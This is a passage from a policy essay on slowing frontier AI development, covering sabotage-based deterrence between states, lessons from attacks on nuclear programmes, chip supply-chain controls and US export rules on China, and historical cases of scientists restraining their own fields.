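When the gain and the loss are equal, a 50% chance of sabotage is enough to deter a project. When the gain is nine times the loss, the chance has to exceed 90%.

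Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND doubt that C is large. They argue that a state loses its project whether it halts the work itself or rivals sabotage it, so it might as well try. C in the formula is then close to zero, and only near-certain sabotage would deter the state. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would also have to spend heavily on protection, and that refusing inspections would reveal its intentions and give rivals grounds for harsher measures. They add that threats aimed at the riskiest research could push even a determined state towards safer methods, which would reduce the danger without necessarily causing much delay.

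Several watchful rivals are a stronger deterrent than one, but they also make a mistaken attack more likely. If three states each have an independent 50% chance of stopping a dangerous project, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. If each also has an independent 5% chance per year of attacking a harmless project, the chance of at least one such attack is 14% in a year and 54% over five years.

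A state that carries out its threat is engaged in attrition, so the delay is limited by the developers it leaves running. Even an attack that stopped every American developer would gain only about seven months, unless Chinese developers stopped too. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks they probably would. He expects a Chinese government worried enough to sabotage American projects to accept limits on its own, because it would otherwise provoke the United States into escalating. Most of the delay would then come from a bargain between the two governments, and sabotage would mainly serve to bring them to it.

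### Would the threat hold?

MAIM requires states to know roughly how far their rivals have progressed, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives several reasons to expect mistakes. Outsiders can count chips and large buildings, but they can see little sign of a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025, even though American agencies were watching China's progress closely. Progress may also be sudden and may happen at many laboratories at once. A state that spies on a rival to check for danger will also look as if it is trying to steal the rival's methods.

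False alarms could outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that intelligence services would raise the alarm in 90% of cases where it is and 10% of cases where it isn't. About two out of three alarms would then be false. A frightened government might attack anyway, because it could lose everything if it ignored a real threat. It might also attack because it feared that its rival was reasoning the same way.

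Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create these fears, with or without MAIM, and that inspections and agreed escalation ladders would reduce them. This is convincing if states adopt those measures along with sabotage. But governments can prepare sabotage alone and in secret, while inspections require a rival's consent. If they prepare only sabotage, a false alarm becomes more likely to end in an attack.

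Critics also say that MAIM lacks clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one, a huge fleet of AI systems that designs the next generation with full autonomy. But a developer can approach this line gradually, and could automate nine-tenths of its research without crossing it. Delaney warns that a series of small steps might never give a rival a clear moment to intervene. Another critic, David Abecassis, fears that fully automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond.

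Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put that last stage at months to years, and that inspections would allow states to agree on an earlier line. They also argue that vagueness is useful. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice a cyberattack on that scale, while a laboratory's research could become fully automatic without anyone noticing that week, so a vague threat gives AI developers less guidance.

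Developers could also disperse their projects or protect them. Delaney lists this among the reasons the United States might keep racing under attack, but he notes, as do Hendrycks and Khoja, that computing power is still highly centralised and would take time and money to protect. This may no longer hold if training comes to need fewer computers or moves to many smaller sites. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI inspectors to help then, but nobody has yet shown that such inspectors would be reliable enough for rival governments to trust.

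Escalation is the most serious risk, because the leading AI projects are in two nuclear-armed countries. AI is now closely tied to their economies and armed forces, so the victim might see an attack on it as more hostile than the attacker intended. The American government might also ignore Chinese warnings, since China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that gradual, well-explained steps would be less likely to cause war than the sudden preventive attacks they expect without MAIM. Without it, a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer war to falling permanently behind.

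Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive and that rivals who disrupt it are defending themselves. International law currently gives this claim of self-defence little support. The UN Charter allows self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and few governments accept that a rival's research programme counts as one.

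Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will carry out sabotage severe enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that all of this happens. These are one researcher's judgements, and small changes to them affect the result a lot. Three estimates of 50% would give 13%, and three of 80% would give 51%. Delaney treats the estimates as largely independent, although he also says that China is less likely to act if it expects a strong American response.

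Delaney treats whether a successful MAIM would be good as a separate question. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who thinks nuclear war would ruin humanity's long-term prospects might prefer the United States to race. In either case, Delaney recommends research on verification, because it would make an agreement possible without anyone carrying out the threat of sabotage.

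Branwen was more sceptical that governments would ever use force. In the late 1940s the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and expected Stalin's Soviet Union to build them, but it chose an arms race over a preventive attack. Branwen thought the case for attacking then was much clearer than any case for attacking chip production, so he was nearly certain that no armed forces would attack chip production to delay AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States also seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it held back then too. Governments have been readier to attack the nuclear programmes of weaker countries.

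### What attacks did to nuclear programmes

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected data on attacks against nuclear programmes from 1941 to 2000, including attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) found that attacks were more likely between countries that had already fought each other or had very different foreign-policy interests, and against highly autocratic governments. Their follow-up, *Attacking the Atom* (2011), found that some attacks delayed the target's programme while others achieved little. Many attacks took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. Governments tend to attack when they expect to succeed, so the historical record probably makes force look more effective than it would be in an average case.

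The most famous example is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, which destroyed the reactor. Iraq never rebuilt it. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no dedicated nuclear weapons programme before the attack. Saddam Hussein started one afterwards, in secret and with much more money and staff. The new programme was badly run and had to take a slower technical route, but ten years after the raid Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The war over Kuwait and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

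Israel's raid may have delayed an Iraqi weapon by years if Iraq would otherwise have made a determined attempt to produce bomb material in the reactor, but it may have brought a weapon closer if Iraq would have kept to the hesitant policy that Braut-Hegghammer describes. The UN Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the raid.

The Kuwait war also showed how much an attacker can miss. When the bombing began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites, but inspectors later found more than 20.

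The best evidence that a strike can work comes from Syria. In 2007 Israel destroyed an almost finished reactor that Syria had built in secret with North Korean help, and no evidence has emerged that Syria built another. The programme depended on one plant and a foreign supplier, and four years later the country was in a civil war. Attrition can work in these circumstances, because Syria had no second project ready to take over.

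Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet as a precedent for covert sabotage. Most experts attribute this malicious software to the United States and Israel. In 2009 and 2010 it damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at an Iranian plant. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. In 2012, the journalist David Sanger reported that Obama administration officials estimated the delay to Iran's program at 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) found much less effect. Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew during the attacks, and she argued that their discovery helped Iran by exposing flaws it could then fix.

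Much heavier attacks began on 13 June 2025, when Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed several leading nuclear scientists. The United States bombed three sites on 22 June. President Trump said the programme had been "obliterated", but the Defense Intelligence Agency initially estimated a delay of only a few months. The Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could enrich some uranium again within months. Iranian officials reported more than 1,000 people killed in the 12-day war.

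Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the agency's inspectors, who could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The attacks destroyed a great deal of equipment but left other governments knowing less about what remained. Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again eight months later, in February 2026, which suggests that they did not consider the problem solved. Because of the second war, nobody will learn how long the first delay would have lasted.

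### Why AI projects would be harder to stop

Each programme that these attacks delayed was run by a single government that had no nuclear weapons. Frontier AI differs in both respects, and in other ways that affect how long a delay would last.

| | Nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects able to take over | None or few in the same country | Eight developers close together, in two countries |
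| What remains after an attack | Expertise and any hidden equipment or material | Expertise, published research and any copies of trained models |
| Other users of the facilities | Few | Businesses and members of the public |
| Point of greatest alarm | Enough material for a bomb | No agreed point |
| Nuclear retaliation | Impossible | Possible |

The main limit on sabotage is that other developers can replace the one attacked. Sabotaging the leading AI developer, like a pause there, would delay the frontier by no more than that developer's lead over its competitors. A longer delay would require attacks on many companies in at least two countries, and the governments of those countries would have strong reasons to treat such a campaign like any other war.

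Rebuilding may also be quicker for an AI developer than for Iran, which has to build each replacement centrifuge. A developer that has kept a copy of a trained model can use it again as soon as it finds enough suitable computers. But frontier training needs very large quantities of advanced chips, which few companies can make, so replacing severe hardware losses could take a long time. Chip controls use this dependence on a few suppliers to restrict AI projects without violence.

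AI also advances much faster than nuclear engineering, so a short delay can be more valuable. Three extra months matter little in a ten-year weapons programme, but they might matter in an AI crisis if the governments involved used them to negotiate, or if safety researchers were close to solving an important problem. Nobody could count on either, and an attack would probably make researchers in the two countries less willing to share their results.

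An attack's effect on later development could outweigh the delay it causes. After the attack on Osirak, Iraq put more resources into its nuclear programme and hid it from outsiders. A government whose AI companies were attacked might likewise merge them into one secret, publicly funded national project. It would also have reason to remove outside evaluators, such as the METR researchers at Anthropic. The attack could thus start the secretive, heavily protected race it was meant to prevent, which Hendrycks and Khoja themselves warn would invite panic.

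## Can control of chips restrain many projects at once?

A rule for a supplier affects everyone who buys from it, whereas an attack on a data centre affects one owner. Branwen based his case for regulating hardware on this difference in *Slowing Moore's Law*. In a network of many independent nodes, no single node matters much, so slowing the field means dealing with a large part of it one node at a time. Other networks are shaped like a bow tie, in which many inputs pass through a narrow knot and then spread out to many uses. The knot is a chokepoint, a supplier or input that many projects need and few can provide, and whoever controls it can steer everything that depends on it. Branwen classed the chip industry as a bow tie because fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing.

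The strength of a chokepoint depends on two numbers. Let s be the share of a necessary input that comes from one supplier, and let r be the fraction of the loss that other suppliers can make up. Restricting that supplier then costs the field

s(1 − r)

of its input. If the supplier has 90% of the market and nobody can replace it, the field loses 90%. If others can make up nine-tenths of the loss, the field loses only 9%.

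Branwen expected replacement to stay difficult because chip factories are expensive. A new one cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and his essay now cites a projected cost of more than $32 billion for a generation due in 2028. Twenty manufacturers could make chips with 130-nanometre features, but only five could make them at 20 to 22 nanometres. Branwen argues that even if regulation pushed production into many smaller factories, progress would still slow, because small factories make chips at a much higher price.

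Branwen also compares chips with nuclear weapons. Many people in the 1940s expected the bomb to spread widely, but few countries have built one, and newcomers' designs have been crude. He concludes that governments can suppress the cutting edge of a technology more easily than its older versions. The comparison is weaker for AI because a developer who cannot get the best chips can often use more of the weaker ones. Anthony Berglas proposed a ban on faster processors before Branwen wrote, but later decided that restricting hardware would not work.

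### What a flood and a fire did to prices

Branwen's main evidence comes from accidents. In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit an area with a quarter of the world's capacity for making hard drives. He had paid $51 for a 1.5-terabyte drive that March, or about 29 gigabytes per dollar. A year later, a drive of the same size cost $100. He had expected storage per dollar to double every year, but the best price he could find in August 2014 was only 33 gigabytes per dollar.

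Critics argued that prices would return to the old trend once the factories reopened, because research had continued during the floods. They thought only repeated losses, bad enough to make new factories a poor investment, would have a lasting effect. Prices did recover, but much later than the industry predicted. The backup company Backblaze paid about four cents per gigabyte in September 2011 and did not get that price again until September 2013.

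The floods probably explain much of those two lost years, but they are a poor explanation for why costs fell more slowly later. Backblaze's costs fell by 45% in the two years to January 2011 and by only 26% in the two years to January 2017, long after the factories had reopened. By then mergers had reduced scores of drive makers to three, which weakened competition, and many customers had moved from desktop computers to tablets. Branwen's baseline was also too optimistic, since Backblaze's costs had never halved every year.

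An explosion at a Japanese chemical plant in July 1993 shows how much a shortage depends on whether the lost supply can be replaced. The plant made most of the world's supply of a resin used to package memory chips. The industry found plenty of alternatives within a week, but the average spot price of memory still rose from $39 to $89 per megabyte in four weeks, partly because speculators bought up stocks. Memory stayed scarce until the end of 1995, though a shortage had been developing before the explosion, and one industry analyst attributes the length of the shortage to other causes.

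Large computer makers such as IBM and Apple had long-term contracts and paid only about $30 extra per machine, while small firms that bought on the spot market had to add $100 to $150. Frontier AI developers are among the largest buyers of chips, so a general shortage would hit universities and start-ups first. To slow frontier developers, a government would have to decide who gets chips or what the recipients may do with them.

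### Who makes and owns AI chips

The supply chain is even narrower now than when Branwen wrote. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. These factories depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon, and the chips need high-bandwidth memory to feed them data fast enough.

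| Stage | Main companies | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | The only supplier |
| Manufacture of advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan), then Samsung and Intel | TSMC makes roughly nine-tenths of the most advanced |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three companies make nearly all of it |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Huawei's 2026 output is under 4% of Nvidia's |
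| Ownership of AI chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | These five held 71% at the end of 2025 |

The figures for Huawei and for ownership come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and measure computing power, not the number of chips. The five owners' share was 63% at the start of 2024, so ownership has become more concentrated since then. Of the AI compute sold since 2022, 72% is located in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

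Design is the least secure of these chokepoints. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that shipments of Google's own chips, which it develops with Broadcom, had doubled in one quarter to the computing power of two million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A rule that covered only Nvidia would therefore miss a lot of computing power, while a rule for TSMC or ASML would affect nearly every designer. These companies are in different countries, so no government controls the whole chain. The United States has the most influence because its rules also cover many foreign products made with American technology.

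### Four ways to use the chokepoint

Governments can use their position in the chain in several ways, which restrict different things.

| Control | What it restricts | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Who may receive chips or chipmaking machines | Smuggling, and renting chips abroad |
| Reports of large purchases | Nothing directly, but officials learn who has the chips | Buyers who hide or split their purchases |
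| Training-compute thresholds | How large a training run may be, or which duties apply to it | Better algorithms |
| Location or usage checks | Where chips may work, or what they may do | Older chips without the checks, and tampering |

A threshold on training compute works because compute is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the time they run. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations (FLOP) would take 10,000 of these chips about 290 days, or 100,000 chips about 29 days. Clusters of that size are expensive and hard to hide. European law uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to decide which developers have extra safety duties, and Californian law uses 10²⁶. Neither law forbids larger runs, so at present the thresholds don't slow developers.

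Location checks could help officials find chips that have changed hands. A server at a known position sends the chip a coded message, and the time the chip takes to reply shows the farthest away it could be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. Checking what a chip is used for is harder, because the check has to distinguish training a model from running it for users without exposing a company's secrets.

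*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls already depend on much of this knowledge. For the controls to work, officials have to know who uses a chip after its sale, whether it has passed through a third country, and whether a restricted buyer is renting equivalent computing power or combining many weaker chips. The controls do not provide any of this information.

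### Four years of American controls on China

American export controls on China are the largest test of chip control so far. They began with restrictions on particular companies, such as Huawei in 2019. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted whole classes of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The policy has changed direction several times since.

| Date | Change | Effect on China's access |
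|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Limits extended to more chips, including Nvidia's H800 | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Never enforced |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to meet the earlier limits | Tighter |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser, until China restricted imports |
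| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Tighter |

Under the H200 licences, shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, outside laboratories had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended in October. It announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

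By then China was restricting imports of the chips more tightly than the United States was restricting exports. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them into the mainland. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them, as The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports. Beijing wants its technology companies to use Chinese processors.

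Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand imported large numbers of American chips and sold computing time to Chinese customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, now claims this has been illegal since 2023, a claim that surprised much of the industry. BIS (2026) described its November rule as a way to bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments.

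Under that rule, exporters need a licence if a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than a set limit, and connected data centres count as one. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. By the arithmetic above, that many chips would take more than ten years to perform a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. Exporters must keep records of a data centre's checks on who owns its customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

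### How many chips did smugglers bring in?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

Epoch based this figure on two estimates. The first started with indictments and press investigations, which described nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that had gone missing or been diverted. In the largest case, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. Epoch assumed that investigators had detected about a quarter of all diversion, allowed for false allegations and arrived at 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales and got 700,000. The detection rate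 in the first estimate is mostly guesswork, and Epoch's range for it is 10% to 80%.

Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch's. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the number smuggled in 2024 alone at about 140,000 chips, or 10% of China's training capacity. China's total supply is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates, about 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, the first of which includes Western computing power that Chinese companies rent. The smuggled chips in Epoch's estimate would make up about a quarter of either total.

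Beijing's import policy left 600,000 H200s stuck in Hong Kong. They have roughly as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China over two years, according to Epoch's median estimate.

### Did the controls hold Chinese developers back?

Chinese executives say the controls hurt. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Both would benefit from looser rules and may be exaggerating. But according to Epoch, Chinese buyers have also paid smugglers one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which they would be unlikely to do if they could easily manage without the chips.

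A rough calculation indicates the size of the effect. Nvidia said in 2023 that China and other restricted destinations had accounted for 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. China has received only about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022, so the controls may have halved its share. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, having half as much compute means being nine months behind.

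The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China, which is equivalent to a lead of about 26 months, but the best Chinese models trail by an average of only seven months. If the same proportion held for the nine months of the compute gap that the controls caused, they would explain two or three months of the lag in capability. This estimate is rough. Chinese developers may have kept up by studying American models, in which case more chips would have helped them less, and American companies use much of their compute to serve customers.

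Lower revenue might also explain part of the compute gap. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, so they could not have matched American spending even in an open market. Beijing's restrictions on the H20 and H200 also reduced China's supply of chips.

DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence that the controls failed than is often claimed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses it to argue that better algorithms can overcome hardware limits. But *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. The company bought good chips through a gap in those rules that Washington did not close until October 2023. The Indian Express reports a study that found numerical patterns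 in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that their developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. If that is right, some of the progress made under the controls came from evading them.

Even where the controls work, they don't slow the field as a whole. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the November rule would not reduce the company's revenue because other customers were waiting for its newest chips. Chips that China cannot get therefore go to developers elsewhere, including the American ones at the frontier. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

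### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics say the controls push China to build its own chip industry, which would make the controls useless. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study that found no evidence of harm to innovation at 30 semiconductor companies. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents than before. This shows that they tried harder, but not that they can make comparable chips in large numbers.

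Chinese chipmakers' output is small so far. Huawei made a reported 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million of its less restricted chips to China, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall from under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory. Huawei's new data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

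SemiAnalysis, a research firm, is more optimistic about China's factories. It expected the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to raise its advanced capacity from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if SMIC made nothing else. Both forecasts can be right, because a processor without fast memory is of little use for AI, and China is furthest behind in memory.

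China subsidised chipmaking long before 2022, so the controls cannot have caused all of its recent effort. Branwen's essay already mentioned heavy subsidies and a Chinese chip architect who hoped to catch up with Intel by about 2031. The effect also depends on what a government restricts. Refusing to sell chips creates a protected market for Huawei, but refusing to sell lithography machines and memory makes it harder for Huawei to supply that market. The critics' argument would best fit a policy that blocked chips but allowed the machines.

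### How the lever weakens

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how long governments will be able to restrain AI if they decide to. His paper considers a system in which states forbid training above a compute threshold, gather large clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that would undermine the threshold. He identifies 15 ways governments could lose this option. The table lists those that affect compute most directly and whether he thinks anyone could reverse them.

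| Development | Effect on compute control | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Dangerous models need less compute | Almost impossible |
| Training spread over many sites | Small clusters can do the work of a large one | Difficult |
| Untracked stocks of chips | Developers can train in secret | Difficult |
| New chip producers | Officials have more factories to watch | Difficult |
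| Tampering with monitors | States stop trusting one another's reports | Yes |
| Release of a dangerous model | Anyone with a few chips can run it | Almost impossible |

Better algorithms limit how long any threshold stays effective. Estimates of how much they reduce the compute needed for a given capability range from threefold to 60-fold a year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. At the slow rate, 1,000 of the same chips could train it after about four years. At the fast rate, 1,000 chips would be enough after about 13 months, and a single chip after less than three years. Barnett concludes that a government that wants to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as hardware.

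Untracked chips make this worse. A frontier training run takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so those in Epoch's median smuggling estimate would be enough for at least six such runs at once if one organisation could gather them. States that expect a ban might also stockpile chips beforehand or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. A developer could stay below any limit on cluster size by spreading training over several sites, and frontier companies continue to publish research on how to do this. The American rule on connected data centres is an early answer, but it relies on owners to disclose the connections.

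Controlling training comes too late once a dangerous model exists. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, and the largest open models, at about a terabyte, fit on a cheap hard drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Governments would have to watch small clusters too, which would be far more intrusive and might not work.

To keep the option open, Barnett recommends that governments:

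- find out where existing AI chips are, and enforce the rules against smuggling
- require new chips to prove their location in order to work
- limit direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead
- restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, so that few countries can make advanced chips
- pay for research on monitors that can withstand tampering by a state
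- make developers report dangerous capabilities, and begin exchanging information with China.

Barnett considers the burden small compared with that of a halt, since developers could keep building better models. Small buyers might disagree, because they would depend on a few cloud companies, some of which compete with them. Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so he wants governments to act early.

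His advice on equipment and his advice on diplomacy are hard to follow together. Limits on chipmaking machines keep the supply chain narrow, but they fall mainly on China, whose cooperation a worldwide limit would need. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, and that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire within weeks. According to the Chinese account, Trump and Xi still promised more cooperation on AI when they met that week.

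## Can AI researchers restrain their own field?

Frontier AI depends on skilled people as well as chips, and both are scarce. If enough researchers refused to help with a dangerous step, developers would struggle to take it even where no law forbade it. Scientists in other fields have tried to restrain their own work several times, with mixed results.

### How scientists slow a field without a law

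Researchers can withhold publication, so that others have to make the same discovery for themselves. This slows those others but not whoever made the discovery, so it doesn't slow the most advanced work. Scientists who don't publish also lose the credit their careers depend on, unless journals find another way to give it. Grace suggests that a journal could verify a result, announce it without details and pay researchers for taking part.

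Scientists can also refuse to do certain work. Refusal works best when few people have the necessary skills, because otherwise an employer can hire someone else. Stigma puts pressure on scientists who don't share their colleagues' concern about the work, because they may lose collaborators, students and invitations. But it works only if colleagues can see what a scientist is doing and the scientist cares what they think.

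Funders and journals have more direct power, because a few of them make decisions that affect hundreds of laboratories. A scientist who breaks a funder's conditions can also lose money for unrelated research. An agreed list of forbidden experiments makes every other method easier to use, because everyone knows what is forbidden and scientists give up little by complying if most research in the field is still allowed.

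Without a gatekeeper, a norm becomes weaker as more groups become able to break it, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If each laboratory has an independent 1% chance of breaking the norm in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 5% with five laboratories and 63% with 100.

### Attempts at restraint in physics and biology

In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had just discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, and a chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, suggesting that physicists keep results about these neutrons private. Joliot's group published its first evidence of the neutrons in March. Szilard and his colleagues in New York delayed their own papers, but Joliot's group rejected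 the plan in April and the New York physicists then published too. On 22 April Joliot's group reported that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. Within days, German physicists wrote to their government about uranium's military uses.

A second attempt in 1940 went much better. With Europe at war, the physicist Gregory Breit arranged for American journals to send papers on fission to a committee that decided which to hold back. After the war, journals printed some of these papers with their original submission dates, so the scientists kept the credit. Enrico Fermi withheld his finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German physicists got a discouraging result for graphite and relied on scarce heavy water instead, though historians disagree about how much this delayed them.

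Secrecy also drew attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging work on a bomb. Secrecy didn't slow the American project either, which Szilard himself had helped to start.

In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues who were worried about recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, published a letter asking scientists worldwide to join them in postponing two kinds of experiment. Some of the signatories had invented the technique and were giving up work of their own. Historians know of no violation in the following seven months. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety precautions that were stricter for experiments with higher estimated risk, while still ruling out the most dangerous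 ones.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines in 1976, and laboratories that ignored them could lose their grants. The NIH relaxed the rules within a few years, once experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than feared. The guidelines did not bind private companies. They also restricted synthetic genes less than natural human ones, which helped the start-up Genentech produce human insulin in 1978, ahead of university teams that used natural genes.

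Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that using it to create a child would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. Three years later He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans, but none had made them public. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

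The norm survived this breach, partly because many governments supported it. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibited heritable editing and found none that explicitly permitted it. He's experiment produced a third child, but by the end of 2025 nobody else had announced such a birth. By then an American start-up, Preventive, had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe, so the norm may soon face commercial pressure.

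The newest case concerns mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to create them and funders not to pay for attempts. Some of the 38, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells. The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so few careers or investments depended on them. They did not ask researchers to stop useful work on single mirror molecules.

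| Case | Groups able to do the work | Who paid | Government support for restraint | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | A dozen or more | Universities and foundations | None | About two months, and never everywhere |
| Fission, from 1940 | Similar, with fewer in neutral countries | Increasingly governments | Strong, because of the war | Until 1945 |
| Recombinant DNA | Few at first, then dozens | Mostly public funders | Strong | Seven months, then guidelines |
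| Heritable editing | Probably hundreds | He raised his own money | Bans in at least 75 countries | Three years until He's breach, and again afterwards |
| Mirror bacteria | None yet | Public and charitable funders | Mostly advice | Two years, without a real test |
| Frontier AI | Eight developers close together | Investors and customers | No law limiting the pace | The pause proposed in 2023 never began |

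Frontier AI resembles recombinant DNA research in that few groups can do it, but the two are funded differently. The NIH could enforce the Asilomar principles because biologists needed its grants. AI companies don't need research grants, and they can leave their best results unpublished, so funders' and journals' conditions hardly affect them. The remaining methods, refusal and stigma, depend most on what individual researchers are willing to give up.

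A single breach can also do more harm in some fields than in others. He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment put three children at risk, but the harm did not spread, and a court could punish him afterwards. A norm against dangerous AI might have to prevent every breach, as a norm against mirror bacteria would.

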